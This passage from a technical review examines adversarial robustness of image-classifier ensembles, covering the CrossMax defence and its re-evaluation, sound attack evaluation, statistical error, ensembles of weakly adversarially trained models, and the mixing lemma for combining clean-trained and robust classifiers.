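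He et al. suspected that combining three detectors helped so little because perturbations that fool one detector can also fool another. Perturbations computed against Gong et al.'s detector got past Feinman et al.'s 96% of the time, but only 21% transferred in the other direction. That low transfer wasn't enough to protect the combination, because the attacker could optimise against all three detectors at once.

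Most of these systems reject suspicious pictures instead of averaging answers, so their results apply only partly to averaged classifiers. In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) tested ordinary ensembles on five security datasets, including malware, network intrusion and spam. They too found that combining models doesn't guarantee more robustness against adaptive attackers.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

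Seven years later, a much more carefully tested ensemble had a similar problem. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) gave a network four copies of each picture at resolutions from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, each with random noise, shifts and changes of colour and contrast. They also took predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because a perturbation that changed the final layer's prediction left those of most earlier layers unchanged.

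Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined the layers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax. It first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, so that no layer can dominate. Then it subtracts from each class's scores the highest score that any layer gives that class, so that no class can win through one outlier. The final score for a class is its third-highest score across layers, or its median score when the rule combines separate models of equal quality. Their strongest version used CrossMax again to combine three such networks.

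They reported 71.88% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training and 78.13% with a little, against the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models, at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The best model on the public leaderboard had 73.71%. On CIFAR-100 they reported 48% and 51%, compared with 43% for the best leaderboard model.

These results deserved to be taken seriously because AutoAttack was the standard test and an image optimised against the model came to look like the target class, as often happens with truly robust models. But 78.13% is 100 pictures out of 128, which gives a standard error of about 3.7 points. The 4.4-point lead over the leaderboard was therefore weak evidence even if the attack was perfect. The same table lists lower accuracies, 73.44% and 72.65%, under the two component attacks, possibly because the model's random noise makes it classify some fooled pictures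 correctly when it sees them again.

Two groups re-tested the defence in late 2024 and published a joint report, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024). They used the released code to train models without adversarial training, then attacked 100 test pictures at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Each row of the table from "computed on a copy" onwards adds a change to the PGD attack in the row above.

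| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy that averages logits instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over repeated random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and repeats, different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this attack with the other group's lowered the figures slightly further, to 10.9% and 13.6%.

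The largest clue is the drop from 54.0% to 32.6%. Transfer attacks are normally weaker than direct ones, but here perturbations computed on a simplified copy worked better against the real defence than those computed on the defence itself. That can happen only if the direct attack was missing adversarial examples, and CrossMax, the part left out of the copy, was hiding them. The noise also hindered the direct attack. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around a picture and found a spiky surface that became much smoother when they switched the randomness off.

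A test by Zimmermann and colleagues would have revealed the problem earlier. It replaces the model's last layer with one built to guarantee that every picture has an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should then succeed on every picture, but the original evaluation's attack succeeded on only 60%.

The first version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, reported near-zero accuracy but had a serious error of its own. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the code ran up to 20 rounds of attack and measured each round's budget from the previous round's output instead of the original picture, so perturbations could grow to 160/255. The figures in the table come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked pictures and checking them with a separate program.

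Fort also reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the model under a properly bounded attack. He argued that some successful attacks also change what people see, citing a lecture audience that agreed with the model's wrong answers on two attacked pictures. Two pictures are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations had a recognisable shape. Fort and Lakshminarayanan didn't release the adversarially trained models behind the 78% figure, so Zhang and colleagues couldn't test that claim. It deserves little weight because it rests on the same kind of attack that overestimated the other models' accuracy by about 50 points.

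### What a sound evaluation includes

The attack should be white-box and target the ensemble's combined output. If part of the combining rule blocks the gradient, the evaluator should compute perturbations on a copy with a smoother rule and then test them on the real ensemble. The evaluator has to work this out for each defence, so running AutoAttack alone isn't enough. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that many small refinements to an attack add only a few points each, but together they can take an already low accuracy to nearly zero.

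Evaluators should increase the number of attack steps until accuracy stops falling. For example, the accuracy of Grefenstette and colleagues' averaged pair of clean-trained models fell from 38% after 20 steps to 2% after 500.

A few simple checks can expose a weak attack. An attack with many steps should lower accuracy more than one with a single step, and an attack that uses gradients should lower it more than one that doesn't. Accuracy should also fall to zero when the budget is large enough to turn any picture into any other. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a network that kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack at ε = 255/255, so the attack must have been failing. A failed check is good evidence that an evaluation is unsound, though an unsound evaluation can still pass all of them.

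A test at a single ε can't reveal this last kind of failure, and it can mislead even when the attack works well. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at a range of ℓ2 budgets. Seventeen of them moved at least five places as the budget changed. A mixture of clean-trained and robust models may well beat a robust model at small budgets and lose to it at large ones, so a result at one ε_test is weak evidence about results at other budgets.

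Scionis and colleagues have the most systematic current method for measuring the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size. They use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes a model's answer instead of testing one fixed budget. If the smallest perturbations found for five pictures are 2, 5, 9, 12 and 20 levels, accuracy is 60% at 8/255 and 20% at 16/255, and one run gives both figures. They run several such attacks and keep the smallest perturbation any attack finds for each picture.

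Running every attack at full length is expensive, so they choose a subset, repeatedly adding computation where it improves the result most per query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the model. To score a subset they use the area under the accuracy curve:

optimality = (A_0 − A_subset) / (A_0 − A_pool)

A_subset and A_pool are the areas that the subset and the full pool of attacks produce. A_0 is what the area would be if accuracy stayed at its clean level up to the budget at which the full pool brings it to zero. A score of 1 means the subset does as well as the full pool.

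They chose the subsets using 17 models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 pictures each. With 12,000 queries per picture, the subset matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models in the ℓ2 norm and on 10 of 13 in the ℓ∞ norm. At the standard ℓ2 budgets, it lowered measured accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points. Most published ensemble results use 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, so for them the newer method is useful more for showing accuracy across budgets than for lowering the measured accuracy.

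All of these attacks follow gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that the attacks don't give faithful results for models that mask their gradients. The attacks would still need the same adaptation as before to work on a vote or on CrossMax.

### How many pictures are enough

Even a perfect attack measures accuracy on a sample of pictures. If a model's robust accuracy is a and the test uses n randomly chosen pictures, the standard error is

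√( a(1 − a) / n )

At 50% accuracy on 1,000 pictures, the standard error is √(0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points. A 95% interval extends about three points either way, so a one-point gain could easily be chance. The standard error is 5 points with 100 pictures and 0.5 points with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. Zhang and colleagues used 100 pictures, which was enough to establish a drop from 62% to 11% but would be far too few to compare two ways of averaging.

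Testing both models on the same pictures can make a comparison sharper, because only the pictures on which they differ matter. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pictures, there are 60 that only the ensemble classifies correctly and 50 that only the single network does. The ensemble's gain is one point with a standard error of about one point, so it could easily be chance. If the counts are 15 and 5, the gain is still one point but the standard error is only 0.45, so the evidence is much stronger. Readers can't tell these cases apart when a paper publishes only the two accuracies.

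The standard error also leaves out differences between training runs. The same networks trained again from other random starting weights would score somewhat differently on the same pictures, so evidence for a small gain has to come from several separately trained ensembles.

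## Can models trained on weak perturbations withstand strong ones once averaged?

Saligrama and Leclerc report that models trained on weak perturbations can withstand stronger ones once averaged. They averaged eight ResNet-18 networks, each trained against ℓ2 perturbations of 0.22. Under an attack of 0.5, the average had the same robust accuracy as a single network trained at 0.5. It was also more than five points more accurate on clean images, because training at 0.22 reduces clean accuracy much less than training at 0.5. This is the most direct evidence that an ensemble can withstand larger perturbations than its members were trained on, but it comes from one short paper.

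### Eight weak models against one strong one

| CIFAR-10 models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.22 | Robust accuracy at 0.35 | Robust accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, ε_train = 0.22 | 92.86% | 81.24% | 71.71% | 59.47% |
| Eight averaged, ε_train = 0.22 | 93.95% | 83.95% | 78.92% | 68.79% |
| One, ε_train = 0.5 | 88.30% | 81.31% | 78.11% | 68.73% |
| Eight averaged, ε_train = 0.5 | 89.36% | – | – | 73.08% |

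The members of each ensemble differ only in their random starting weights, and the attacker has to fool their average. The attack was presumably PGD with its default number of steps, as in training.

The near-tie between 68.79% and 68.73% is by design. Their method is to fix a target budget and lower ε_train as far as possible without letting the average do worse at the target than a single model trained there. For a target of 0.5, they could go down to 0.22. The real finding is how low ε_train could go, and how much clean accuracy that saved: 5.65 points. (The paper calls this a 6.4% increase, which is the same gain relative to 88.30%.)

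However, comparing eight networks with one overstates the ensemble's advantage. Eight networks trained at 0.5 reach 73.08% under attack, so at equal computation weak training gains 4.6 points of clean accuracy and loses 4.3 points of robust accuracy. Training a single model at 0.22 instead of 0.5 gains about the same clean accuracy but loses 9.3 points under attack. Averaging therefore roughly halves the robust accuracy lost to weak training.

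Most of the gain in robust accuracy comes from averaging the first few models. With ε_train and ε_test both at 0.5, robust accuracy was 68.73% for one model, 71.19% for two, 72.53% for four, 73.08% for eight and 73.37% for sixteen. Clean accuracy peaked at eight models and was slightly lower at twelve and sixteen. Saligrama and Leclerc didn't publish the same series for models trained at ε = 0.22, so it isn't clear whether four weak models would have matched the strong one.

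They did repeat the matching exercise at other budgets:

| Eight models, each trained at | Equivalent single model, trained at | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 2.4 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 2.2 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 1.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.8 | 0.38 |

Saligrama and Leclerc summarise this as a rule of thumb that each member needs to withstand only about half the target budget. However, the ratio falls from about 2.3 to 1.8 as the budgets grow, and a constant difference of about 0.35 fits the last four rows at least as well. The two rules diverge at larger budgets, where eight models trained at 1.0 would match a single model trained at 2.0 under the first rule but only one trained at about 1.35 under the second. Neither rule can hold at all smaller budgets. A constant difference would make eight clean-trained models as robust as one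 model trained at 0.35, which is hard to believe because Grefenstette and colleagues found that averaging two clean-trained networks gave no lasting protection. Saligrama and Leclerc give the underlying accuracies only for the first row.

The weak ensemble's lead over the single strong model shrinks as the perturbation budget grows, from 5.65 points on clean pictures to 2.64 at a budget of 0.22, 0.81 at 0.35 and 0.06 at 0.5. If this trend continues, the strong model is ahead at any larger budget, so the ensemble probably matches it only up to 0.5, the budget it was tuned for. Scionis and colleagues found such a reversal between pairs of ordinary defences, with one leading at the standard budget and the other just beyond it.

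### What Jensen's inequality proves

Saligrama and Leclerc also offer a theoretical argument, based on Jensen's inequality. A convex function is one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl. Its value at an average of several points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. Cross-entropy is convex in the probabilities and also in the logits, so the argument covers both ways of averaging. (The paper doesn't specify which one they used.)

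Let f_n(x) be the output of member n for picture x, and let all members have equal weight. For any one perturbation δ, Jensen's inequality gives

L( mean of f_n(x + δ), y ) ≤ mean of L( f_n(x + δ), y )

For instance, if two members assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the correct class, their losses are 0.22 and 1.61, which average 0.92. The average of the two probabilities is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69.

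The inequality holds for every δ, so it also holds when the attacker picks the worst one:

max over δ of L( mean of f_n(x + δ), y ) ≤ max over δ of [ mean of L( f_n(x + δ), y ) ]

On the right-hand side a single perturbation still has to work against all the members. Letting the attacker choose a separate perturbation for each member can only increase the losses:

max over δ of [ mean of L( f_n(x + δ), y ) ] ≤ mean of [ max over δ of L( f_n(x + δ), y ) ]

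Averaging over all pictures then shows that the ensemble's worst-case loss is at most the average worst-case loss of its members. Because the proof uses true worst cases and doesn't depend on any particular attack, gradient masking can't invalidate it.

A lower loss can go with a lower accuracy, so the theorem doesn't support Saligrama and Leclerc's stronger conclusion that ensembling robust models "can only improve adversarial accuracy". Suppose three members classify an attacked picture into one of two classes, and they assign the correct class probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. Two of the three are right, but the averaged probability is 0.43, so the ensemble is wrong. Consistent with the theorem, its loss is still lower than the members' mean loss (0.84 against 1.11). If every picture were like this one, the members would average 67% robust accuracy and the ensemble would have 0%.

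The theorem also compares the ensemble only with its own members. It guarantees that an ensemble of eight models trained at 0.22 has, under an attack of 0.5, a loss no higher than the average loss of those models. It doesn't compare the ensemble with a single model trained at 0.5, which is the comparison that matters here. It also doesn't guarantee any improvement, since the two losses are equal when the members are identical. Only experiments show that an ensemble of weakly trained models is equivalent to a single model trained on stronger perturbations.

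The bound is almost useless for a mixture with clean-trained members. Suppose an attack drives a clean-trained model to a loss of 20 and a robust model to a loss of 0.5, and the two have equal weight. The theorem limits the ensemble's loss to 10.25, but only a loss below 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) guarantees a correct answer. With two classes, averaging logits gives a loss of about 9.8, which is close to the bound. Averaging probabilities gives a much lower loss, but the two-class ensemble still answers incorrectly. The robust model gives the correct class a probability of 0.61, so the average probability is at least 0.30 and the loss is at most 1.2.

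### Joining features instead of outputs

None of the eight averaged models was clean-trained. Saligrama and Leclerc came closer to combining clean-trained and adversarially trained networks with a model they call a composite. They trained one network at 0.4 and another at 0.05, so the second is nearly clean-trained. They then removed each network's last layer, joined the features that had fed into those layers, and trained a single new last layer on them with PGD at 0.4, keeping the rest of both networks fixed.

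The last layer is linear, so each logit is the sum of a part from the robust features and a part from the nearly clean ones. A composite is therefore close to logit averaging, except that the new layer learns a weight for each feature. If an attack can easily change some feature of the nearly clean network, training can reduce that feature's weight while keeping the others.

To compare models across budgets, Saligrama and Leclerc propose the area under the curve of accuracy against budget:

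AUC(ε_target) = (1/ε_target) · ∫ A(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε_target

The AUC is the average of A(ε), the accuracy under an attack of size ε, over all attack sizes up to the target. This is a sensible measure for a defender who doesn't know how strong the attack will be, or whether there will be one.

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.5 | Published AUC | AUC by the trapezoid rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
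| One model, ε_train = 0.5 | 88.30% | 68.73% | 0.767 | 0.801 |
| Eight models, ε_train = 0.22 | 93.95% | 68.79% | 0.781 | 0.825 |
| One composite | 91.36% | 67.95% | 0.769 | 0.809 |
| Two composites, weighted 90:10 | 91.61% | 69.99% | 0.783 | 0.819 |

The second composite in the last row uses 0.3 instead of 0.4. The pair of composites has a higher published AUC than the eight-model ensemble and needs only four networks. That ranking depends on how one computes the area from four measurements. The published figures match the sum of each interval's width times the accuracy at its upper end, which leaves out clean accuracy. The trapezoid rule, which averages the accuracy at both ends, ranks the eight-model ensemble first.

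A single composite gains three points of clean accuracy over the model trained at 0.5 and loses 0.8 points under attack. Some of this difference could come from training at 0.4 instead of 0.5. Saligrama and Leclerc don't report a single model trained at 0.4, so their results can't show what the nearly clean features added.

Liu and Zhao (2021), in *Towards Both Accurate and Robust Neural Networks without Extra Data*, include that missing baseline for a very similar design. They trained ten Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 9/255. They then joined the features of various subsets of these networks, excluding the one trained at 9/255, and trained a new last layer on clean images and images perturbed at 8/255. They attacked the whole combined model at 8/255.

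| Networks joined | Clean accuracy | After 20 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 alone | 85.15% | 54.06% |
| 0 and 8/255 | 86.25% | 52.44% |
| 0, 4/255 and 8/255 | 90.00% | 51.96% |
| All nine, from 0 to 8/255 | 91.08% | 53.38% |
| Six, from 3/255 to 8/255 | 91.01% | 53.94% |

Adding a clean-trained network to the robust one gained 1.1 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.6 points under attack, which is a poor exchange. The networks trained at intermediate budgets were much more useful. Six of them together gained almost six points of clean accuracy at practically no cost in robustness, and adding the three weakest made no real difference. (Another table in the paper has 53.33% for what appears to be the same six-network model, so gaps of half a point mean little.)

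Liu and Zhao explain this by the largest change that an attack of fixed size can cause in a network's logits. This change shrinks as ε_train grows. If the curve of the change against ε_train is concave (bends downwards), averaging a weaker and a stronger network gives a smaller change than one network trained halfway between them. They measured the curve and found that it isn't concave below 3/255, where the weakest networks are so unstable that including them does more harm than good. The explanation fits their results but is incomplete, because a smaller change in the logits helps only if the averaged model was at least as far from a mistake as the single network before the attack.

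The gain also holds, at least in part, under AutoAttack. A model made of six slightly deeper networks had 90.93% clean accuracy and 53.05% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 85.77% and 52.08% for one network trained at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 60.68% to 70.54%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 26.59% to 27.36%. Size alone doesn't explain the gain in clean accuracy, because one very wide network with 50% more parameters than the six together reached only 87.67%, with 54.08% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD.

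Five of the six networks were trained with perturbation budgets below the 8/255 used in the test, so the result gives some support to the idea that weakly adapted models can contribute to robustness against stronger attacks. But the sixth network and the new last layer were both trained at the full 8/255. Liu and Zhao didn't publish results for a plain average of the outputs, which they set aside because it can't select features.

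### Would the gain survive a stronger attack?

Chance can't explain the main result. Averaging raised the weak models' accuracy at 0.5 by 9.3 points, and with 10,000 test images the standard error of each accuracy is about half a point. Saligrama and Leclerc report the best configurations from five runs, which tends to inflate results. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 five times with each of several adversarial training methods, and the spread in accuracy under AutoAttack was at most about 0.3 points. This suggests that picking the best of five would add a few tenths of a point, perhaps somewhat more under a different set-up. That is small compared with 9.3 points but larger than the 0.06-point difference between the weak ensemble and the strong model. It could also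 explain part of the lead of the two composites, whose 90:10 weights look like the result of a search.

The choice of attack is a more serious problem. Saligrama and Leclerc didn't use AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published the same year. A PGD attack with too few steps can make an ensemble look more robust than it is, and there are two reasons to expect this error to be larger when the members were trained on weak perturbations.

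In Saligrama and Leclerc's figures, averaging eight models removes about 14% of the errors when the test budget equals the training budget, both at 0.22 and at 0.5. When models trained at 0.22 face larger attacks, averaging removes 25% of the errors at 0.35 and 23% at 0.5. Models trained on weak perturbations may make more varied mistakes beyond their training budget, which would leave more for averaging to correct. But the averaged model may also be harder for PGD to search, as Grefenstette and colleagues' clean-trained pair was. These figures can't separate the two explanations.

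The other reason comes from Liu and Zhao's single networks, which they attacked at 8/255 with 10 and then 20 steps of PGD.

| ε_train | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 15.10% | 10.71% | 4.4 points |
| 2/255 | 31.48% | 27.41% | 4.1 points |
| 4/255 | 44.63% | 42.65% | 2.0 points |
| 6/255 | 50.16% | 48.76% | 1.4 points |
| 8/255 | 54.76% | 54.06% | 0.7 points |

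A short attack overstates robustness more for networks trained on weaker perturbations. If the same holds for Saligrama and Leclerc's models, a longer attack would lower the weak ensemble's accuracy by perhaps a point more than the strong model's. An ensemble could also lose more accuracy than its members do. The exact tie at 0.5 would therefore probably disappear, but it would take a much larger error to eliminate the whole 9.3-point gain over a single weak model.

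Averaging still helps under strong attacks when the members were trained at the test budget. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) tested pairs of Wide ResNets at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, using two of AutoAttack's components followed by an attack that aims at particular wrong classes. Averaging the predictions of two separately trained networks raised robust accuracy by 1.25 points, from 54.44% to 55.69%. With CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, the average reached 56.35%, a gain of 3.8 points over one network. Saligrama and Leclerc's gain of 2.5 points from two models at a matched budget falls between these two gains, so that part of their results looks sound.

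The same paper also shows how much better single models have become. It tested networks at an ℓ2 budget of 128/255 (about 0.5) with the same combined attack. One Wide ResNet trained with CutMix had 91.35% clean accuracy and 76.12% robust accuracy. The average of eight ResNet-18s trained at 0.22 is 2.6 points better on clean images but 7.3 points worse under a probably weaker attack, and the eight models together have more than twice as many parameters. Averaging copies of the Wide ResNet trained on weak perturbations might improve the trade-off further, but the paper doesn't test this.

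### Tests beyond the training budget since 2020

No published work appears to replicate Saligrama and Leclerc's central result, either with their original set-up or with AutoAttack. Later work on ensembles mostly uses the same budget for training and testing. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) trains ensemble members one after another so that each corrects the mistakes of the earlier ones, and uses 8/255 throughout. *Two is Better than One* (2025) builds an ensemble from pruned copies of a network and also uses 8/255 for every attack. Redgrave and Czajka tested single models at four budgets, but the largest was the 8/255 used in training.

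In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tested a single model beyond its training budget. The model was a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, with an equal mix of clean pictures and pictures perturbed by up to 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm. Under 20 steps of PGD with three random starts, its accuracy was 72.98% at 0.1 and 8.35% at 0.2. Saligrama and Leclerc's model trained at 0.22 still had 59.47% accuracy at more than twice its budget, so averaging had many correct predictions to combine. If each model is wrong on more than nine pictures in ten, a vote would lower accuracy even if the models failed independently. Whether models trained on weak perturbations can withstand strong ones together therefore depends on how quickly each model's own accuracy falls as the perturbations grow, which differs a great deal between datasets and norms.

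Some evidence from a related method doesn't depend on any attack. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of a picture with random noise added and returns the most common answer. If the underlying model gives that answer with probability P under noise of standard deviation σ, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(P)

can change it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of pictures that the smoothed model classifies correctly with at least that much guaranteed protection. Because this is a proof and not a failed attack, masking can't inflate it. Averaging helps here too. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, found that ensembles of 3 to 10 models had an average certified radius 5% to 21% larger than that of their best member, because averaged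 outputs vary less from one noisy copy to the next.

Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, published figures that allow a comparison like Saligrama and Leclerc's, with random noise in place of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, an existing ensemble method called SWEEN had the following certified accuracy:

| | No perturbation | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
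| One model, noise 0.25 | 76% | 37% | 22% | 0% |
| SWEEN ensemble, noise 0.25 | 77% | 46% | 30% | 0% |
| One model, noise 0.5 | 64% | 38% | 28% | 15% |
| SWEEN ensemble, noise 0.5 | 68% | 44% | 34% | 20% |

At radii of 0.5 and 0.75, the ensemble trained with weak noise beats the single model trained with twice as much noise, and it scores 13 points higher on unperturbed pictures. At 1.0 it certifies nothing, because the formula with σ = 0.25 requires P to be at least 0.99997 at that radius. A limited number of noisy copies can't establish a probability that high, however many models the ensemble contains. This limit comes from the method of proof, so the ensemble might still withstand many real attacks of that size.

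## How much weight can clean-trained models carry?

All eight of the networks Saligrama and Leclerc averaged had some adversarial training. A clean-trained model is riskier to include, because a white-box attacker can usually make it assign almost all its probability to a wrong class using only part of the perturbation budget. An ensemble can still include such a model if the other members outweigh it. Bai and colleagues proved how much weight on the other members is enough when the ensemble averages probabilities. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) gives a shorter version of the same result.

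### The mixing lemma

The ensemble has a clean-trained part with total weight c and a robust part with total weight w = 1 − c. Each part can contain any number of models, because an average of several models' probabilities is still a set of probabilities.

Let y be the correct class and i any other class. On a perturbed picture, the mixture's lead for y over i is

P_y − P_i = c · [p_y(clean) − p_i(clean)] + w · [p_y(robust) − p_i(robust)]

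Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the first bracket can't be lower than −1. The second bracket is at least as large as the robust part's margin. Let m be the smallest value of that margin over the whole perturbation ball, meaning all perturbations with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_test. Then

P_y − P_i ≥ −c + w · m

The right-hand side is zero or more whenever

m ≥ c/w = (1 − w)/w

and in that case no perturbation within the budget can put another class ahead of y. This completes the proof.

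Suppose the clean-trained part has 20% of the weight and the robust part's margin never falls below 0.3. The mixture's lead is then at least −0.2 + 0.8 · 0.3 = 0.04, so its answer stays correct. If the robust part's margin can fall to 0.2, the bound is −0.04, which no longer guarantees a correct answer.

The proof holds for any clean-trained part, even if the attacker knows everything about both parts. But it requires the true minimum margin m, and an estimate of m from an attack may be too high.

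### The permitted clean share

Replacing w with 1 − c and solving for c gives

c ≤ m/(1 + m)

| Smallest robust margin, m | Largest clean share, c | Clean-trained models in an equally weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | one in two |
| 0.8 | 44% | four in nine |
| 0.5 | 33% | one in three |
| 0.25 | 20% | one in five |
| 0.1 | 9% | one in eleven |

If k of N equally weighted models are clean-trained, the robust part needs a margin of at least k/(N − k). One clean-trained model among five requires a margin of 0.25, and two among five require 0.67. An even split requires a margin of 1, which a softmax can approach but never reach, so no real model can guarantee the answer. At the largest clean-trained share that a given margin permits, the worst case is a tie, so the share should be slightly smaller in practice.

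When there are several robust models, m is the smallest margin of their average. It is at least the average of their individual smallest margins. For example, if four robust models have smallest margins of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and −0.4, m is at least 0.35. That is enough to add one clean-trained model with equal weight, even though an attack can fool one of the four robust models.

### One share for many pictures

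The smallest margin differs from picture to picture, but a fixed average uses the same c for all of them. The lemma therefore guarantees correct answers only on pictures for which m ≥ c/(1 − c). With no clean-trained models, these are all the pictures on which the robust part withstands every attack within the budget. As c increases, the pictures with the smallest margins lose the guarantee first.

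Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use this to choose the weight in *MixedNUTS*. They attack the robust model and record its margin on each picture it still classifies correctly. They then decide what fraction of these correct answers to protect, find the margin q that this fraction meets or exceeds, and set the robust model's weight to w = 1/(1 + q). For example, if the robust model is right on 1,000 attacked pictures and the aim is to protect 950 of them, q is the 51st-smallest margin. If q is 0.25, the robust model gets a weight of 0.8 and the clean-trained model gets 0.2. Their attack is a version of AutoAttack that keeps the smallest margin it finds, and running it on 1,000 CIFAR-100 pictures takes about an hour on one graphics processor.

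A larger clean share is useful because the lemma also applies to the robust part's mistakes. If the robust part misclassifies an unperturbed picture with a margin above c/w, the clean-trained part can't correct it. The clean-trained part can correct only mistakes with margins below 0.25 at a clean share of 20%, and below 0.5 at 33%. Mixing therefore works best when the robust part is less confident in its mistakes on clean pictures than in its correct answers under attack, as Bai and colleagues found for the networks they tested.

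A large permitted share doesn't guarantee that the clean-trained model will help much. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) points out that multiplying a model's outputs by a constant changes its margin but not its robustness. With two classes, a robust model whose logits differ by 1 has a margin of 0.46, which permits a clean share of 32%. Doubling its logits raises the margin to 0.76 and the permitted share to 43%, but it also makes the robust model more confident in its mistakes on clean pictures, so they are harder for the clean-trained model to correct. If the robust model were always completely certain, the clean-trained model could not change any answer for w above one half.

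Making the clean-trained model more confident doesn't affect the guarantee, because the proof already assumes that the model is certain of a wrong class. Both papers therefore round its probabilities to 1 for its top class and 0 for the rest. The mixture then returns the clean-trained model's answer when the robust part's probability for its own top class exceeds its probability for that answer by less than c/w, and returns the robust part's answer otherwise.

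### How far the guarantee reaches

A larger perturbation ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one, so m can only fall or stay the same as ε_test grows. Bai and colleagues estimate how fast it can fall using Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of a class's probability is the most that the probability can change per unit of perturbation. Let L_y and L_i be the constants for the correct class and another class in the robust part, and let m_0 be the lead of y over i on the clean picture. A perturbation of size r can lower p_y by at most L_y · r and raise p_i by at most L_i · r, so the lead is still at least

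m_0 − r · (L_y + L_i)

The lemma requires this to be at least c/w. The mixture therefore keeps the correct answer up to a radius of

r = (m_0 − c/w) / (L_y + L_i)

where i is the class that gives the smallest result. The formula works in any norm, provided the Lipschitz constants use the same one. It also works with local constants, which need to hold only within the perturbation ball around the picture.

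For a clean-input margin of 0.8 and w = 0.8, c/w is 0.25, so the numerator falls from 0.8 to 0.55 and the certified radius is about 31% smaller than that of the robust model alone. The same clean share shrinks the radius by a larger fraction on pictures classified with less certainty. The radius is half that of the robust model alone at a clean-input margin of 0.5, and zero at 0.25.

To show that the constants can be small enough to be useful, Bai and colleagues tested a Wide ResNet trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. They used 20 steps of PGD to look for the largest change in each class's probability within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The changes they found averaged 0.125. If the correct class loses that much and its closest rival gains as much, the margin falls by 0.25. The table shows what would happen to a picture with a clean-input margin of 0.8 if the margin kept falling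 at that rate.

| ε_test (ℓ∞) | Remaining margin | Permitted clean share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 44% |
| 8/255 | 0.55 | 35% |
| 16/255 | 0.30 | 23% |
| 24/255 | 0.05 | 5% |

Real margins probably fall faster, because the 0.125 is an average over ten classes, most of which may barely change, while the guarantee depends on the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. Mądry and colleagues' network lost about 41 points of accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, and its margin must have fallen below zero on each newly misclassified picture. The decline may well be steeper beyond ε_train, since training does nothing to limit changes there.

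The main difficulty with adding clean-trained models to weakly adapted ones is that the weakly adapted models already make many errors under stronger attacks. Under an ℓ2 attack of 0.5, Saligrama and Leclerc's average of eight models trained at 0.22 was wrong on 31% of pictures. The smallest margin on those pictures is negative, so the lemma gives no guarantee for them at any clean share. The margins on the remaining pictures are probably smaller than under a weaker attack, but Saligrama and Leclerc didn't publish them, so the clean share that the lemma permits for their ensemble is unknown.

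Sadig and colleagues found that giving more weight to the stronger members of certified ensembles became more useful at larger radii, where margins are smaller. Their ensembles didn't mix clean-trained and robust models, but the pattern fits the lemma.

### A tighter radius for smoothed models

If the robust part uses randomised smoothing with noise of standard deviation σ, Bai and colleagues can prove a larger ℓ2 radius:

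r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(w · p_y) − Φ⁻¹(w · p_j + c) ]

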